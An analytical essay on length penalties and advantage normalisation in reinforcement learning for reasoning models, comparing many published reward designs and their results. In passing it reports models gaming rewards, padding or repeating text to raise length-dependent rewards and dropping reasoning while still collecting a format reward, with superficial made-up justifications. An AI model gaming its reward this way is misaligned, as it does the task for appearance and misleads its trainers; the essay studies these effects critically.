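A quick guess now has a positive expected reward only if its chance of being right exceeds 10/12, or 83%. Yeo and colleagues found that reasoning grew longer as they lowered the reward for right answers relative to wrong ones, and they interpreted this as risk aversion learned in training.

The cosine reward removes the incentive for a fast wrong answer but creates one for padding. Suppose accuracy on the slow-starting question stays at 70% beyond eight thousand tokens. With the 14,336-token generation limit that Yeo and colleagues used, stretching the attempt from eight thousand to twelve thousand tokens raises its average reward from −0.24 to 0.55 with no gain in accuracy. With enough training, the model did something similar, repeating itself on hard questions instead of learning to solve them. It also used "alternatively," a rough sign of trying another approach, less often. A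 penalty on repeated strings of words shortened the reasoning and improved test results.

That experience is a reason for caution about *Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on a medical reasoning model trained with the same reward. The model's outputs grew gradually longer in training. The report presents this as a sign of more thorough reasoning, but padding would also make the outputs longer. Zhu and Li describe a method called AutoThink, in which the reward for wrong answers also rises with length.

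### Later designs

Several later designs follow Arora and Zanette in giving wrong answers one fixed score. *Think Right* (2025) gives a length reward only to right answers. In an initial experiment, favouring shorter attempts drastically reduced both length and accuracy, so the final version guarantees a small bonus to right answers longer than the median. The baselines in *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) include the group-normalised penalty from the Kimi work and Think When You Need, which gives all wrong answers the same low reward.

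Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, replaced the discount with a bonus that fades with length. A right answer earns 1 + α/length^γ, and a wrong one earns zero. With α = 4 and γ = 0.5, the bonus is 0.2 at 400 tokens and 0.04 at 10,000, so the reward hardly distinguishes between long right answers. Their seven-billion-parameter model scored 55.7% on AIME 2024 with 9,056 tokens, against 48.7% with 9,721 for the Arora and Zanette method. (The test has 30 problems, so the gap amounts to about two of them.)

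The bonus, though, grows without limit as answers get shorter. A right answer of ten tokens earns about 2.26. On the slow-starting question, a ten-token guess would average 0.45 and the full attempt 0.64. If the full attempt raised the chance of a right answer only to 40%, the guess would have the higher average reward.

A length limit can also penalize long wrong answers, even when the explicit length penalty applies only to right ones. In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025) scored right answers 1, wrong answers 0 and answers that overran the limit −1, then applied a further length penalty to right answers only. Suppose seven of eight attempts are wrong but within the limit, and the eighth overruns. The average score is −0.125, so the seven wrong answers are above average, and training that compares attempts within a group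 makes them more likely. Tan and colleagues found that such cases could reduce accuracy. They corrected for this by never letting a wrong answer count as better than average or a right answer as worse than average.

They also made the length penalty depend on difficulty. With their settings, a right answer one standard deviation longer than the average right answer loses 0.16 if all eight attempts are right, but only 0.07 if two are. Nohara and colleagues tested another method, DRPO, which shares credit among right answers so that longer ones get less, but always a positive amount.

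The same principle applies to penalties on things other than length. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty meant to keep visible deliberation out of a language model's non-thinking mode. It reduced the reward for each right answer according to how many words such as "wait" and "hmm" the answer contained. Near the end of training, responses to mathematics questions averaged 0.6 of these words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty.

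Additive length penalties are still used, and they can work. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-7B on a yes-or-no task called Flawed Fictions, with a penalty that rose to 0.5 at the maximum length. Both accuracy and efficiency improved. A response at a tenth of the maximum length loses only 0.05, so a modest gain in accuracy is enough to outweigh the penalty.

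### A direct comparison

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, compared a length reward on right answers with the same kind of reward on all answers. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and kept the rest of the set-up the same. They averaged the results over five sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 58.9% | 4,765 |
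| No length reward | 62.4% | 3,974 |
| Length reward on right answers only | 63.3% | 2,710 |
| Length reward on all answers | 60.2% | 4,658 |

Restricting the length reward to right answers gave better accuracy and much shorter responses than applying it to all answers. If the length formula was the same for wrong answers, the shortest wrong answer received a reward of about 1.29 and the longest right answer 1.05, which should have pushed the model towards quick guesses. But the model trained with the length reward on all answers gave responses 17% longer than those of the model trained with no length reward.

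Han and colleagues attribute this to short wrong answers and long right answers earning similar rewards, which weakened the pressure to shorten the right ones. That could explain why the length reward lost its effect, but not why the responses were longer than with no length reward.

In the same set of runs, the team applied the length reward only to right answers and raised its weight from 1.0 to 1.5, leaving the weight on correctness nearly unchanged. The average response grew from 2,710 tokens to 4,482, and accuracy fell to 60.3%. In this set-up, a stronger reward for brevity could produce longer answers even when wrong answers received none of it.

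How the team built its training groups may be part of the reason. Of the twelve attempts at each question, nine were longer attempts that the team had cut off at 25%, 50% or 75% of their length and forced to a conclusion, so the policy had not chosen to stop in any of them. Rewarding one of these reinforces the opening of a long piece of reasoning and a brief forced ending, which may teach the policy little about when to stop. Repeating the comparison without forced cuts would test this explanation.

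## How group-relative training enlarges a small cost

The break-even prices above come from comparing average rewards, but most reasoning models are trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which rescales the rewards before it updates the model. With this rescaling, even a price far below break-even can push the model strongly towards short answers. The rescaling can also lower the probability of correct answers.

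### From rewards to advantages

GRPO spread after DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DRPO*, set out the procedure. For each question, one round of training goes like this:

1. The current policy writes a group of G answers, often 8 or 16.
2. The reward function gives each answer a score, rᵢ.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. The result is the answer's advantage:

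 Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

4. The trainer raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one. Larger advantages cause larger changes, up to a limit per round.

The group average estimates how well the policy usually does on the question. Some other methods train a second network to make that estimate.

Now take a group of four wrong answers under an additive reward, at two very different effort prices per thousand tokens.

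| Tokens | Reward at λ = 0.05 | Advantage | Reward at λ = 0.0005 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −0.025 | +1.34 | −0.00025 | +1.34 |
| 1,000 | −0.050 | +0.45 | −0.00050 | +0.45 |
| 1,500 | −0.075 | −0.45 | −0.00075 | −0.45 |
| 2,000 | −0.100 | −1.34 | −0.00100 | −1.34 |

The advantages are the same because λ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, so any positive λ gives these four values. Four wrong answers of 1,000, 1,001, 1,002 and 1,003 tokens would also get them, since only the relative spacing of the lengths matters.

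Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, derive the same cancellation for groups in which every answer is right. Their derivation includes ε, a small constant that trainers add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the cancellation approximate. If ε is 0.0001, the advantages halve only when the penalty in the example falls to about 0.0002 per thousand tokens.

### A price that stops mattering

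Normalization enlarges the length penalty much less when a group contains both right and wrong answers. Adding four right answers of the same four lengths to the group above, with λ = 0.05, raises the standard deviation to about 0.50, nearly all of it from the gap between right and wrong. The shortest and longest wrong answers are then 0.15 apart in advantage, compared with 2.68 in the all-wrong group.

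Very hard questions therefore push the model towards shorter responses far more than their rewards suggest. As a result, training can favour guessing even when working earns a higher average reward. Suppose a guess at a hard question is never right, working for four thousand tokens succeeds 5% of the time, and the reward deducts 0.01 per thousand tokens. Working earns 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01 on average, slightly more than the zero earned by guessing.

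In groups of 16 with eight guesses and eight full attempts, every attempt fails 66% of the time, which gives each guess an advantage of +1 and each attempt −1. When one attempt succeeds, the eight attempts have an average advantage of only +0.18. Across all such groups, the average advantage of a full attempt is about −0.59, so training makes guessing more common even though guessing earns less reward on average.

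Lowering the cost coefficient λ barely helps unless it reaches zero. As λ approaches zero, the average advantage of working approaches −0.57. At exactly zero it jumps to +0.09, because the answers in an all-wrong group then all get the same reward and produce no update. Applying the cost only to correct answers has the same benefit, as long as λ is small enough that those answers still earn a clearly positive reward.

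Applying the cost only to correct answers doesn't help when every answer in a group is right. If the policy solves a question 95% of the time, about 44% of groups of 16 will be all correct. In those groups, the shorter answers get full-sized positive advantages, however small the bonus for brevity. This is often harmless on easy questions, but the pressure to shorten doesn't ease as answers approach the length at which they start to fail.

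Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, report results that fit this account. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the reward of Arora and Zanette with weights of 0.2 and 0.01. After 800 steps, its MATH-500 answers averaged 1,265 tokens at the larger weight and 1,349 at the smaller, compared with 5,788 under GRPO without a length cost. The smaller weight, one-twentieth of the larger, shortened answers almost as much. Accuracy was 60.5% at the larger weight, 76.0% at the smaller and 87.2% without the cost. On AIME 2024, where groups with only correct answers should be much rarer, all three runs scored about 41%.

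Part of this comes from the reward, which measures length in standard deviations. When answers to an easy question converge to similar lengths, a few extra tokens count as a large deviation. GRPO then divides by a standard deviation again.

The cancellation is only partial over a whole training run, because many groups contain both correct and incorrect answers. Chang and colleagues trained a model of the same size with GRPO at penalties of 0.2 and 0.5 per thousand redundant tokens. The smaller penalty gave 4.0% higher accuracy and 4.4% less shortening.

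### The ACOER experiments

Lee and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of length rewards under GRPO. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 15,000 mathematics problems for up to 1,200 steps, in groups of 16, and changed only the reward. One of the rewards was their own, ACOER (Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward).

| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
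| None (the starting model) | 88.8% | 5,553 | 30.0% |
| Correctness only (step 1,000) | 88.8% | 4,091 | 33.3% |
| Uniform length penalty | 68.0% | 561 | 0.0% |
| Fixed bonus for short right answers | 84.4% | 2,255 | 10.0% |
| ACOER | 88.4% | 2,134 | 36.7% |

The uniform penalty subtracts 0.3 × ℓ/L from every answer's reward, where ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens and L is the limit of 8,192. That is about 0.037 per thousand tokens. At step 400 the model still had 86.8% accuracy and used 3,279 tokens.

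Putting the MATH-500 results into that reward gives roughly 0.68 for the starting model, 0.75 at step 400 and 0.66 at the end. The policy passed the length that scored best and kept shrinking. In the Llama run described earlier, the score rose while accuracy fell, as it should when guessing pays. Here both fell, so the price alone doesn't explain the collapse. (The training questions differed from the test questions, so the sums are only a rough guide.)

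Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to length penalties on wrong answers. They argue that the penalty applies a weak but constant pressure to shorten in groups with both right and wrong answers, and causes sudden large updates in all-wrong groups. To test this, they kept a bonus of up to 0.3 for short right answers and varied β, the weight of the length term on wrong answers.

| β | Accuracy and tokens at step 400 | At step 800 | At step 1,200 |
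|---|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 84.4%, 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 87.8%, 2,778 | 67.8%, 970 | 59.6%, 591 |
| 0.01 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 65.8%, 901 |
| 0.05 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 62.8%, 832 | 61.8%, 991 |
| 0.10 | 86.8%, 3,874 | 82.8%, 1,812 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

All three runs with a positive β collapsed, even at β = 0.01. Lee and colleagues conclude that any continuous length signal on wrong answers triggers the failure.

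Their printed formula penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones. It gives a wrong answer −β(1 − ℓ/L), so an almost empty wrong answer loses nearly the full β and one that reaches the limit loses nothing. If the code matched the formula, these runs favoured longer wrong answers and collapsed anyway. Training also collapsed with two other published rewards in the same comparison, GRPO-LEAD and ReCut, which don't fit the explanation either. As printed, GRPO-LEAD gives every wrong answer −1, and ReCut penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones. Among the rewards that led to collapse, only the uniform penalty favours short wrong answers. A sign error in the printed formulas could explain some of these mismatches.

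The two runs with β at zero also make it harder to attribute the collapses to β. One of them collapsed by step 600, as early as the run at 0.01 and earlier than the runs at 0.05 and 0.10. If half of all runs collapsed whatever the value of β, all three runs with nonzero β would still collapse one time in eight. All five runs shared the bonus for short correct answers, so that bonus is at least as plausible a cause.

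Lee and colleagues recognize this second route to collapse and attribute it to over-compression of right answers. They describe the other run at zero as stable, but it may have been collapsing more slowly. Its answers were still getting shorter at the end, and its MATH-500 accuracy had dropped 3.4 points in the last 200 steps. On OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, it scored 33.2%, down from the starting model's 55.3%.

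Their mathematical argument also overstates the effect. They argue that as wrong answers converge on one length, the standard deviation approaches zero and the advantages grow to infinity. But the proof holds the difference in length fixed while the spread of lengths vanishes, when in fact both shrink at the same rate. With two answers of different lengths, the advantages are always +1 and −1. In a group of G answers, the largest possible advantage is √(G − 1), reached when all the answers but one are identical. For 16 answers, that is 3.87.

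Part of the argument still holds, because trivial differences in length receive full-sized updates. Repeated over hundreds of steps, these updates could do the damage even if none of them is unusually large.

### What ACOER changes

ACOER pays a wrong answer nothing for its length and a right answer 1 + α·g(ℓ/B), where

g(x) = log(1 + 5(1 − x)) / log 6.

It differs from a fixed penalty on all answers in three ways:

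- Only right answers receive a length term.
- The budget B follows the policy. It equals 85% of a running average of right-answer lengths, with a floor of 512 tokens.
- The weight α starts at 0.02 and rises by 2% at each update. If accuracy has dropped by two points or more over the past 100 steps, α falls by 5% instead. It always stays between 0.01 and 0.50.

On MATH-500, ACOER cut tokens by 62% with almost no loss of accuracy. The reduction was largest on the easiest of the five difficulty levels, where average length fell from 2,814 tokens to 603 and accuracy stayed at 97.7%. On the hardest level, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%, a larger drop than the overall result shows.

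It is less clear why the method held up. The printed formula is undefined once ℓ/B reaches 1.2, which happens when a right answer is only 2% longer than the running average. The code must therefore limit the bonus, and that limit determines how training treats long right answers. The adjustments to α also cancel in all-right groups, for the reason Chang and colleagues give, so they can protect accuracy only through groups that mix right and wrong answers.

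Lee and colleagues also found that the share of groups in which every reward is identical may give early warning of a collapse. It stayed below 0.35 in stable runs but passed 0.5 in collapsing runs about 200 steps before accuracy fell. Groups with identical rewards produce no update from the reward, so this looks more like a loss of variety among the answers than a burst of very large updates. The share is easy to log, and 200 steps is enough time to stop a run.

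The evidence comes from one small model, and most rewards had a single run. By the paper's criterion, training with the fixed bonus avoided collapse in one of two runs, so one surviving run of ACOER is weak evidence of how often it would fail. The paper counts collapses across 14 cases but describes only 11 configurations. Lee and colleagues consider the accuracy gains over other stable methods too small to be statistically significant.

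### How right answers come to be punished

Subtracting the group average can also cause training to make a right answer less likely, if the penalty for length lowers that answer's reward below the average of its group.

Li, Chen and colleagues illustrate this with six answers, three right and three wrong. Without a length cost, each right answer has an advantage of +1. With one, the right answers of 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens earn 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20, and the wrong ones earn zero. The average is 0.255, so the advantage of the longest right answer drops from 1 to −0.17. (The formula above gives −0.18. The small difference comes from how one calculates the standard deviation.)

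*Think Twice* works out exactly when this happens for its own reward. It is the technical report on Metis-1.6, two language models that a single researcher built from scratch. Let p be the share of a group that is right, q the share of right answers that count as short, and d the amount that a long right answer loses. The group average is p[1 − d(1 − q)], and a long right answer earns 1 − d. Its advantage is therefore negative when

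p > (1 − d) / (1 − d(1 − q)).

With the Metis reward's median split, d and q are both one half, so the threshold is two thirds. A group of 16 needs the 11 right answers mentioned earlier to exceed it. With d at 0.1, the threshold rises to about 95%, which the group exceeds only if all 16 answers are right.

The formula also shows that if even one answer in a group is wrong, a small enough length penalty leaves every right answer with an above-average reward, and so a positive advantage. Li, Lou and colleagues argue that when nearly all answers in a group are right, some right answers must get a non-positive advantage however small the penalty is, but this is strictly true only when every answer is right.

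The Metis training run shows the expected pattern. It trained a reasoning-specialized version of the larger model on this reward for 78 steps.

| Step | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Median tokens on GPQA | HMMT February 2026 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.86% | 978 | 12.12% |
| 40 | 43.94% | 1,122 | 36.36% |
| 50 | 41.41% | 1,002 | 42.42% |
| 78 | 34.34% | 676 | 24.24% |

By step 78, more than 56.7% of the answers in the average group were correct, and in some groups more than two thirds were. *Think Twice* attributes the decline to the negative advantages and argues that short reasoning cannot be the cause, since the model did well with short answers at step 40. But by step 78 the answers were another 40% shorter and the length budget had tightened to 1,240 tokens, so the timing supports the paper's explanation but does not separate it from these other changes.

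Lee and colleagues recommend a yes-or-no length threshold, which they consider safe because, at almost any length, a slightly shorter answer earns no more. The Metis reward uses such a threshold but sets it at the group's own median length. The threshold therefore falls as the answers get shorter, and training usually still has a longer half to discourage.

An earlier stage of the Metis project suggests that a model that learns to answer easy questions briefly will also answer hard ones briefly. Three quarters of the prompts in that stage were formatting and tool-calling tasks, which the model could complete in 150 to 400 tokens. None were science questions. After 198 steps, the model's median response on GPQA Diamond had shrunk from 13,857 tokens to 2,687, and its accuracy had fallen from 52.02% to 43.43%.

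Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, offer a different diagnosis, which they call the dilution of the length baseline. Suppose right answers earn 1 − γℓ and wrong ones earn zero. Before the division by the standard deviation, a right answer's advantage is

(1 − p) − γ(ℓ − pL),

where L is now the average length of the right answers. If a quarter of the group is right and L is 4,000 tokens, the formula compares each right answer with 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000. Peng and colleagues conclude that wrong answers make the length penalty too severe, especially on hard questions.

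GRPO also divides the advantage by the group's standard deviation. In that example, with γ at 0.1 per thousand tokens, a right answer of average length has an advantage of 0.45 before the division, compared with 0.75 without the length cost. If all the right answers have that length, the standard deviation shrinks in the same proportion, so the final advantage is 1.73 with or without the cost.

Their own results also show the largest loss of accuracy on GSM8K rather than on AIME 2025, the hardest test. Under GRPO with a linear length penalty, the accuracy of DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview fell by 9.7 points on GSM8K, from 86.9%, and by 3.6 points on AIME 2025, from 31.1%. Wrong answers are much rarer on GSM8K, so dilution should matter less there, while groups in which every answer is right should be more common. Those groups can't be the whole explanation either, because accuracy on MATH-500 started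 at 90.1% and fell by only 1.0 point.

### Keeping right answers above zero

The Metis repair is one line of code that sets any negative advantage of a right answer to zero. Training still makes short right answers more likely and wrong answers less likely. Some pressure to shorten remains, because probability that moves to short answers has to come from other answers. Three other specialized Metis models were trained with the change, and the HMMT score of one rose from 12.12% to 33.33%. The reasoning model had already finished training and was not retrained, so there is no direct test of the repair.

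DRPO (Decoupled Reward Policy Optimization) replaces the GRPO advantage altogether. It raises the probability of right answers and lowers that of wrong ones in two separate terms. Each right answer has a positive weight:

w = exp(s/t) / average of exp(s/t) over the right answers,

where s is 1 minus the answer's length as a share of the maximum, and t is a setting that makes the preference for brevity stronger as it falls. With a maximum of 8,000 tokens and t at 0.2, the three right answers in the example get weights of about 1.49, 1.09 and 0.43.

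Li, Chen and colleagues compared each method with a version of itself without the length reward. On a 7-billion-parameter model, DRPO cut average length by 51%, from 3,053 tokens to 1,502, and lost 2.6% of its performance. The Arora and Zanette reward cut length by 38% and lost 7.1%. On GSM8K, DRPO cut the length of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses from 1,563 tokens to 356 and lost 1.1%.

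A trainer could also compute separate advantages for correctness and length, then add them with a fixed weight. If each were standardized separately and length had a weight of 0.1, the four wrong answers at the start of this section would have advantages of ±0.13 and ±0.04 instead of ±1.34 and ±0.45. Halving the weight would halve these advantages, so the size of the length penalty would matter again.

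Peng and colleagues go further with DDCA (Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage). An answer's correctness advantage is its score of 1 or 0 minus the average score of the other answers, with no division by a standard deviation. The length advantage compares a right answer only with other right answers, and is zero for a wrong answer. DDCA also weakens the length term on hard questions. When every answer is right, the correctness advantage is zero, so the longer answers still have negative advantages, but the weight on length caps their size, however small the spread of lengths.

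On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, DDCA averaged 68.5% accuracy and 4,908 tokens over four mathematics tests, compared with 64.6% and 4,747 for GRPO with the linear penalty. Peng and colleagues also tested a version that kept the difficulty adjustment but computed the length advantage over the whole group, including wrong answers. On AIME 2025, it scored 25.4% with 11,111 tokens, compared with 26.5% and 9,616 for the full method. Including wrong answers in the comparison made the answers longer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that dilution makes the penalty too severe.

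Group relative reward rescaling, the method of Li, Lou and colleagues, keeps GRPO and multiplies the reward by

1 / (1 + αℓ/ℓ̄),

where ℓ̄ is the average length in the group. Wrong answers stay at zero whatever their length. At their setting for mathematics, α = 0.33, a right answer of average length keeps 75% of its value and one twice as long keeps 60%. They chose the largest α at which a right answer of average length almost never fell below the group's average reward. A seven-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 60.1% on AIME 2024 with 7,923 tokens, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 for GRPO without a length cost.

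That criterion fails whenever all the answers are right and their lengths differ, so Li, Lou and colleagues drop those groups from training. Chang and colleagues do much the same by switching to DAPO, a variant of GRPO that updates the model only on groups containing both right and wrong answers. Filtering removes the cases in which the weight on length cancels completely, but it also discards the questions the policy answers most reliably, which are usually the safest ones for learning to answer briefly.

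## What training runs with a length cost show

Length and accuracy can fall together in training for at least two reasons. The reward may favour shorter answers, or the training method may make answers shorter than the length with the highest reward. Published test scores help separate the two because they allow a rough estimate of the reward at each length. In some runs, reasoning also shrank with no length cost in the reward, so a length cost may not always explain the shortening.

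### One price on four tests

*Selective Latent Thinking* also reports how the Llama run with a penalty of 0.005 per token did on three sets of arithmetic problems other than GSM8K. The last column below shows the accuracy of a separate Llama model trained to answer without reasoning, which is a fair estimate of what a guess would achieve.

| Test set | Accuracy at steps 0, 30 and 50 | Tokens | Average reward | Accuracy with no reasoning |
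|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.9%, 41.6%, 35.6% | 78.4, 48.2, 29.4 | 0.147, 0.175, 0.209 | 21.2% |
| GSM-Hard | 15.3%, 12.2%, 8.1% | 97.3, 59.7, 39.5 | −0.334, −0.177, −0.117 | 5.0% |
| SVAMP | 64.3%, 60.7%, 54.3% | 40.1, 25.7, 16.6 | 0.443, 0.479, 0.460 | 43.7% |
| MultiArith | 97.8%, 92.2%, 83.9% | 41.3, 27.7, 17.7 | 0.772, 0.784, 0.751 | 41.7% |

The rewards were calculated from test averages, not taken from the training log. They also leave out the KL term, an extra penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

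On GSM8K, a model that did no reasoning would earn about 0.212, slightly more than the policy earned at step 50, so the reward favoured losing accuracy there. The break-even penalty is about 0.0042 per token, slightly below the reward's 0.005. On GSM-Hard, it is only about 0.0011.

MultiArith doesn't fit this account. About 41 tokens of reasoning raise accuracy on it from 42% to 98%, so the break-even penalty is about 0.0136 per token, nearly three times the actual one. The policy still cut its answers by more than half, lost 14 points of accuracy and ended with a lower reward than it started with. On SVAMP the reward peaked at step 30 and then fell. The policy probably learned to be brief on harder problems, where that raised the reward, and did the same on easier ones, where it didn't, although GRPO's rescaling of rewards could have had the same effect. Either way, accuracy on a question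 can fall even when the penalty is low enough to make reasoning worthwhile.

The paper's main method penalized tokens twice as heavily, at 0.01 each, and did not collapse. It applied the penalty only to right answers, and the model could replace stretches of text with compact internal vectors that carried no penalty. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 43.7% to 46.5% during training, while the written reasoning stayed at about 31 tokens. Full-length written reasoning would have earned about 0.12 under this reward, less than a guess would, but the compressed reasoning earned about 0.32. The higher penalty was tolerable because the remaining written reasoning was short. The comparison can't show how much exempting wrong answers helped, and the paper did not measure confidence in either run.

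### Raising the penalty on larger models

*Implicit Compression Regularization* reports training runs that used weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 on each of two length penalties. One penalty applied to answers beyond a fixed length. The other, the Kimi rule, scored each answer by where its length fell between the shortest and longest in its group. With both penalties, a larger weight made answer length and accuracy fall faster.

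Models trained with more weight on length also lost more accuracy for the same reduction in tokens, when tested on problems from three mathematics competitions that were not in the training data. The weight therefore does more than select a point on a fixed curve of accuracy against length. This may be because responses shorten too quickly for the policy to learn how to solve the problems concisely.

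During training, the researchers also tracked the correlation between correctness and length among answers to the same question. The correlation began negative, meaning right answers tended to be shorter than wrong ones, and moved towards zero. They read a negative value as a sign of overthinking and a positive one as a sign of underthinking.

Logging how the correlation changes is useful, but its sign is a weak guide to when to stop. Accuracy was already dropping while the correlation was still rising toward zero, so a developer who waited for it to turn positive would act too late. A negative correlation doesn't prove that cutting is safe either. An attempt may run long because it is stuck, and stopping it earlier would not make it right. The correlation is also an average over a whole batch, which can hide questions that need more work.

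For the main comparison, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B with several rewards. The averages below cover seven mathematics tests.

| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 68.4% | 8,809 | 61.9% | 94.8% |
| Correctness only | 69.5% | 5,689 | 61.9% | 96.1% |
| Penalty beyond a fixed length | 66.3% | 4,712 | 54.8% | 94.5% |
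| Kimi rule | 60.3% | 2,993 | 43.8% | 93.3% |
| Extra weight on the shortest right answer | 71.3% | 4,716 | 67.0% | 95.1% |

The last row is the paper's own method. It rewards only correctness and adds a separate push towards the shortest right answer in each group. Groups with no right answer get no push.

That method and the fixed-length penalty produced answers of almost the same average length, but their accuracy differed by five points. Shorter answers don't have to be less accurate, and accuracy depends a lot on which short answers the training reinforces. The fixed-length penalty also favours short wrong answers over long wrong ones, while the extra push favours only right answers.

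The damage also varied with the model. On a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, training for correctness alone gave 60.6% accuracy with 7,384 tokens. The Kimi rule gave the same accuracy with 5,792 tokens, and the fixed-length penalty gave 61.6% with 5,585. Penalties that harmed Qwen3-4B did not lower this model's average accuracy. The paper gives no error bars, and the researchers measured only length and accuracy, so these runs don't show whether the penalties affected confidence.

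### A sharp switch in a timing experiment

In *Interoception*, a 2026 Stanford course project, Singh trained Qwen3-4B using a reward with two competing goals. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Each puzzle had a time budget of between 1 and 40 seconds on a simulated clock, and a running message showed the time left. A right answer earned 1 point. Any answer within the budget also earned a full timing bonus, which shrank as an answer ran over.

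| Largest timing bonus | Accuracy | Correlation between answer time and budget | Puzzles answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 15% | 0.79 | 100% |
| 0.10 | 39% | −0.09 | 52% |
| 0.15 | 50% | −0.06 | 58% |
| 0.30 | 17% | 0.90 | 100% |

With a bonus of 0.10 or 0.15, the model did not keep to time. With a bonus of 0.30, it kept to time almost perfectly but solved barely more puzzles than before training. None of Singh's other rewards combined high accuracy with good timing either.

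The experiment illustrates how a modest change in one weight can be followed by a switch from one objective to another, much as behaviour can switch at the break-even penalty. It is not a direct case of early stopping with confident wrong answers, because answering faster within the budget earned no extra reward, and the model that met the budget used about 90% of its time.

The reward alone doesn't explain the switch, though. The model trained with a bonus of 0.30 kept to time, but it could earn at most 0.47 on average (0.17 for correct answers plus the 0.30 bonus). The model trained with a bonus of 0.15 was right half the time, so under the same reward it would have earned at least 0.50, even without a timing bonus. Training with the larger bonus therefore produced behaviour that earned less. The untrained model already kept to time, so the policy may have stayed near its starting point.

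The difference between the results with bonuses of 0.15 and 0.30 could also be due to chance, because Singh trained only one model per setting, with a single random seed. In three related runs, Singh fixed the bonus at 0.30 and varied how heavily the timing formula penalized early answers. The models with the weakest and strongest penalties kept to their time budgets, but the one with the middle penalty did not, and its accuracy was 34%. Singh attributes this odd result to the run rather than the setting. Singh uses "calibration" to mean keeping to a time budget, and did not measure how confident the answers were.

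### Reasoning that disappears without a length cost

Reasoning can shrink even when the reward ignores length, so a penalty on effort might not be what causes collapse. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to judge whether online content breaks a given rule. When they rewarded only the right label, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, until it was doing little more than answering true or false.

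It is unclear whether the missing reasoning would have helped. Liu and colleagues started with a reward for accuracy and format, then added one for explanations within a target length range. On one Qwen model, this raised F1, a score that combines precision and recall, from 0.47 to 0.54, but the error ranges overlapped. On another, F1 stayed at 0.49. A further reward for explanations that met a quality rubric raised the two models to 0.60 and 0.61, so better explanations may have helped more than longer ones.

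Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas would score better on a benchmark. A right prediction earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model could gain or lose another point for format, depending on whether it included markers for its reasoning and its answer. Partway through one run, the model stopped writing any reasoning between the markers and still collected the format reward.

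Mule and colleagues then penalized responses shorter than 600 characters and strengthened the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The model began repeating three or four sentences before its answer. Training it first on a small set of written explanations worked better. It then kept giving coherent reasons under one training method, but under another its reasons grew shorter over time and became superficial. For example, it said one idea was "more recent" when neither description gave a date.

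Accuracy hardly differed across the three training set-ups. It was 72.7% for the one in which reasoning disappeared and 71.4% for both of the others. A version trained on labelled examples to answer directly, without reasoning, scored 77.1%. On a separate set of idea pairs collected by other researchers, the model whose reasoning shrank scored 67.5% and the one with coherent reasoning scored 61.8%. More reasoning of the kind these models produced would not have improved their predictions, so the runs fail the first test of early stopping with confident wrong answers.

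Reasoning could get shorter for several reasons even when the reward doesn't penalise length. If a direct answer is as accurate as a reasoned one, a correctness reward favours neither, and small biases in the training method can decide the length. Standard GRPO has such a bias because it averages each answer's update over its tokens, so each token in a short correct answer gets a larger update than each token in a long one. But Mule and colleagues used two variants of GRPO designed to correct for length bias, and reasoning disappeared or shrank under both, so this bias can't be the full explanation.

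A cap on length can act as a length penalty even when the reward doesn't include one. In the Qwen3 runs described above, training for correctness alone shortened answers by 35%. But the researchers cut off training answers at 8,192 tokens, while the starting model averaged 8,809 tokens on tests with a limit twice as high. Many training attempts must have ended without an answer and scored zero, which would favour finishing sooner. These zero scores would also make the correlation between correctness and length more negative. The distilled DeepSeek model had the same cap but shortened its answers by only 3%, so the effect of a cap also depends on the model.

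Removing the length cost can lengthen reasoning. When Singh rewarded correctness alone, accuracy on Countdown rose to 55%, but the model overran its time budget by a factor of four on average and gave no answer to 42% of the puzzles. *Selective Latent Thinking* reports a similar result for a model that could either write out its reasoning or compress it. When trained for accuracy alone, the model used about 24 reasoning tokens, twice as many as an equally accurate version trained to keep most of its reasoning compressed.

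On Countdown, a search puzzle, the model finds more solutions when it reasons for longer. In the moderation and forecasting tasks, it chose between two options, so a guess was often right and reasoning added little. This suggests that under a correctness reward, responses get longer on tasks where more reasoning improves accuracy and can get shorter on other tasks.

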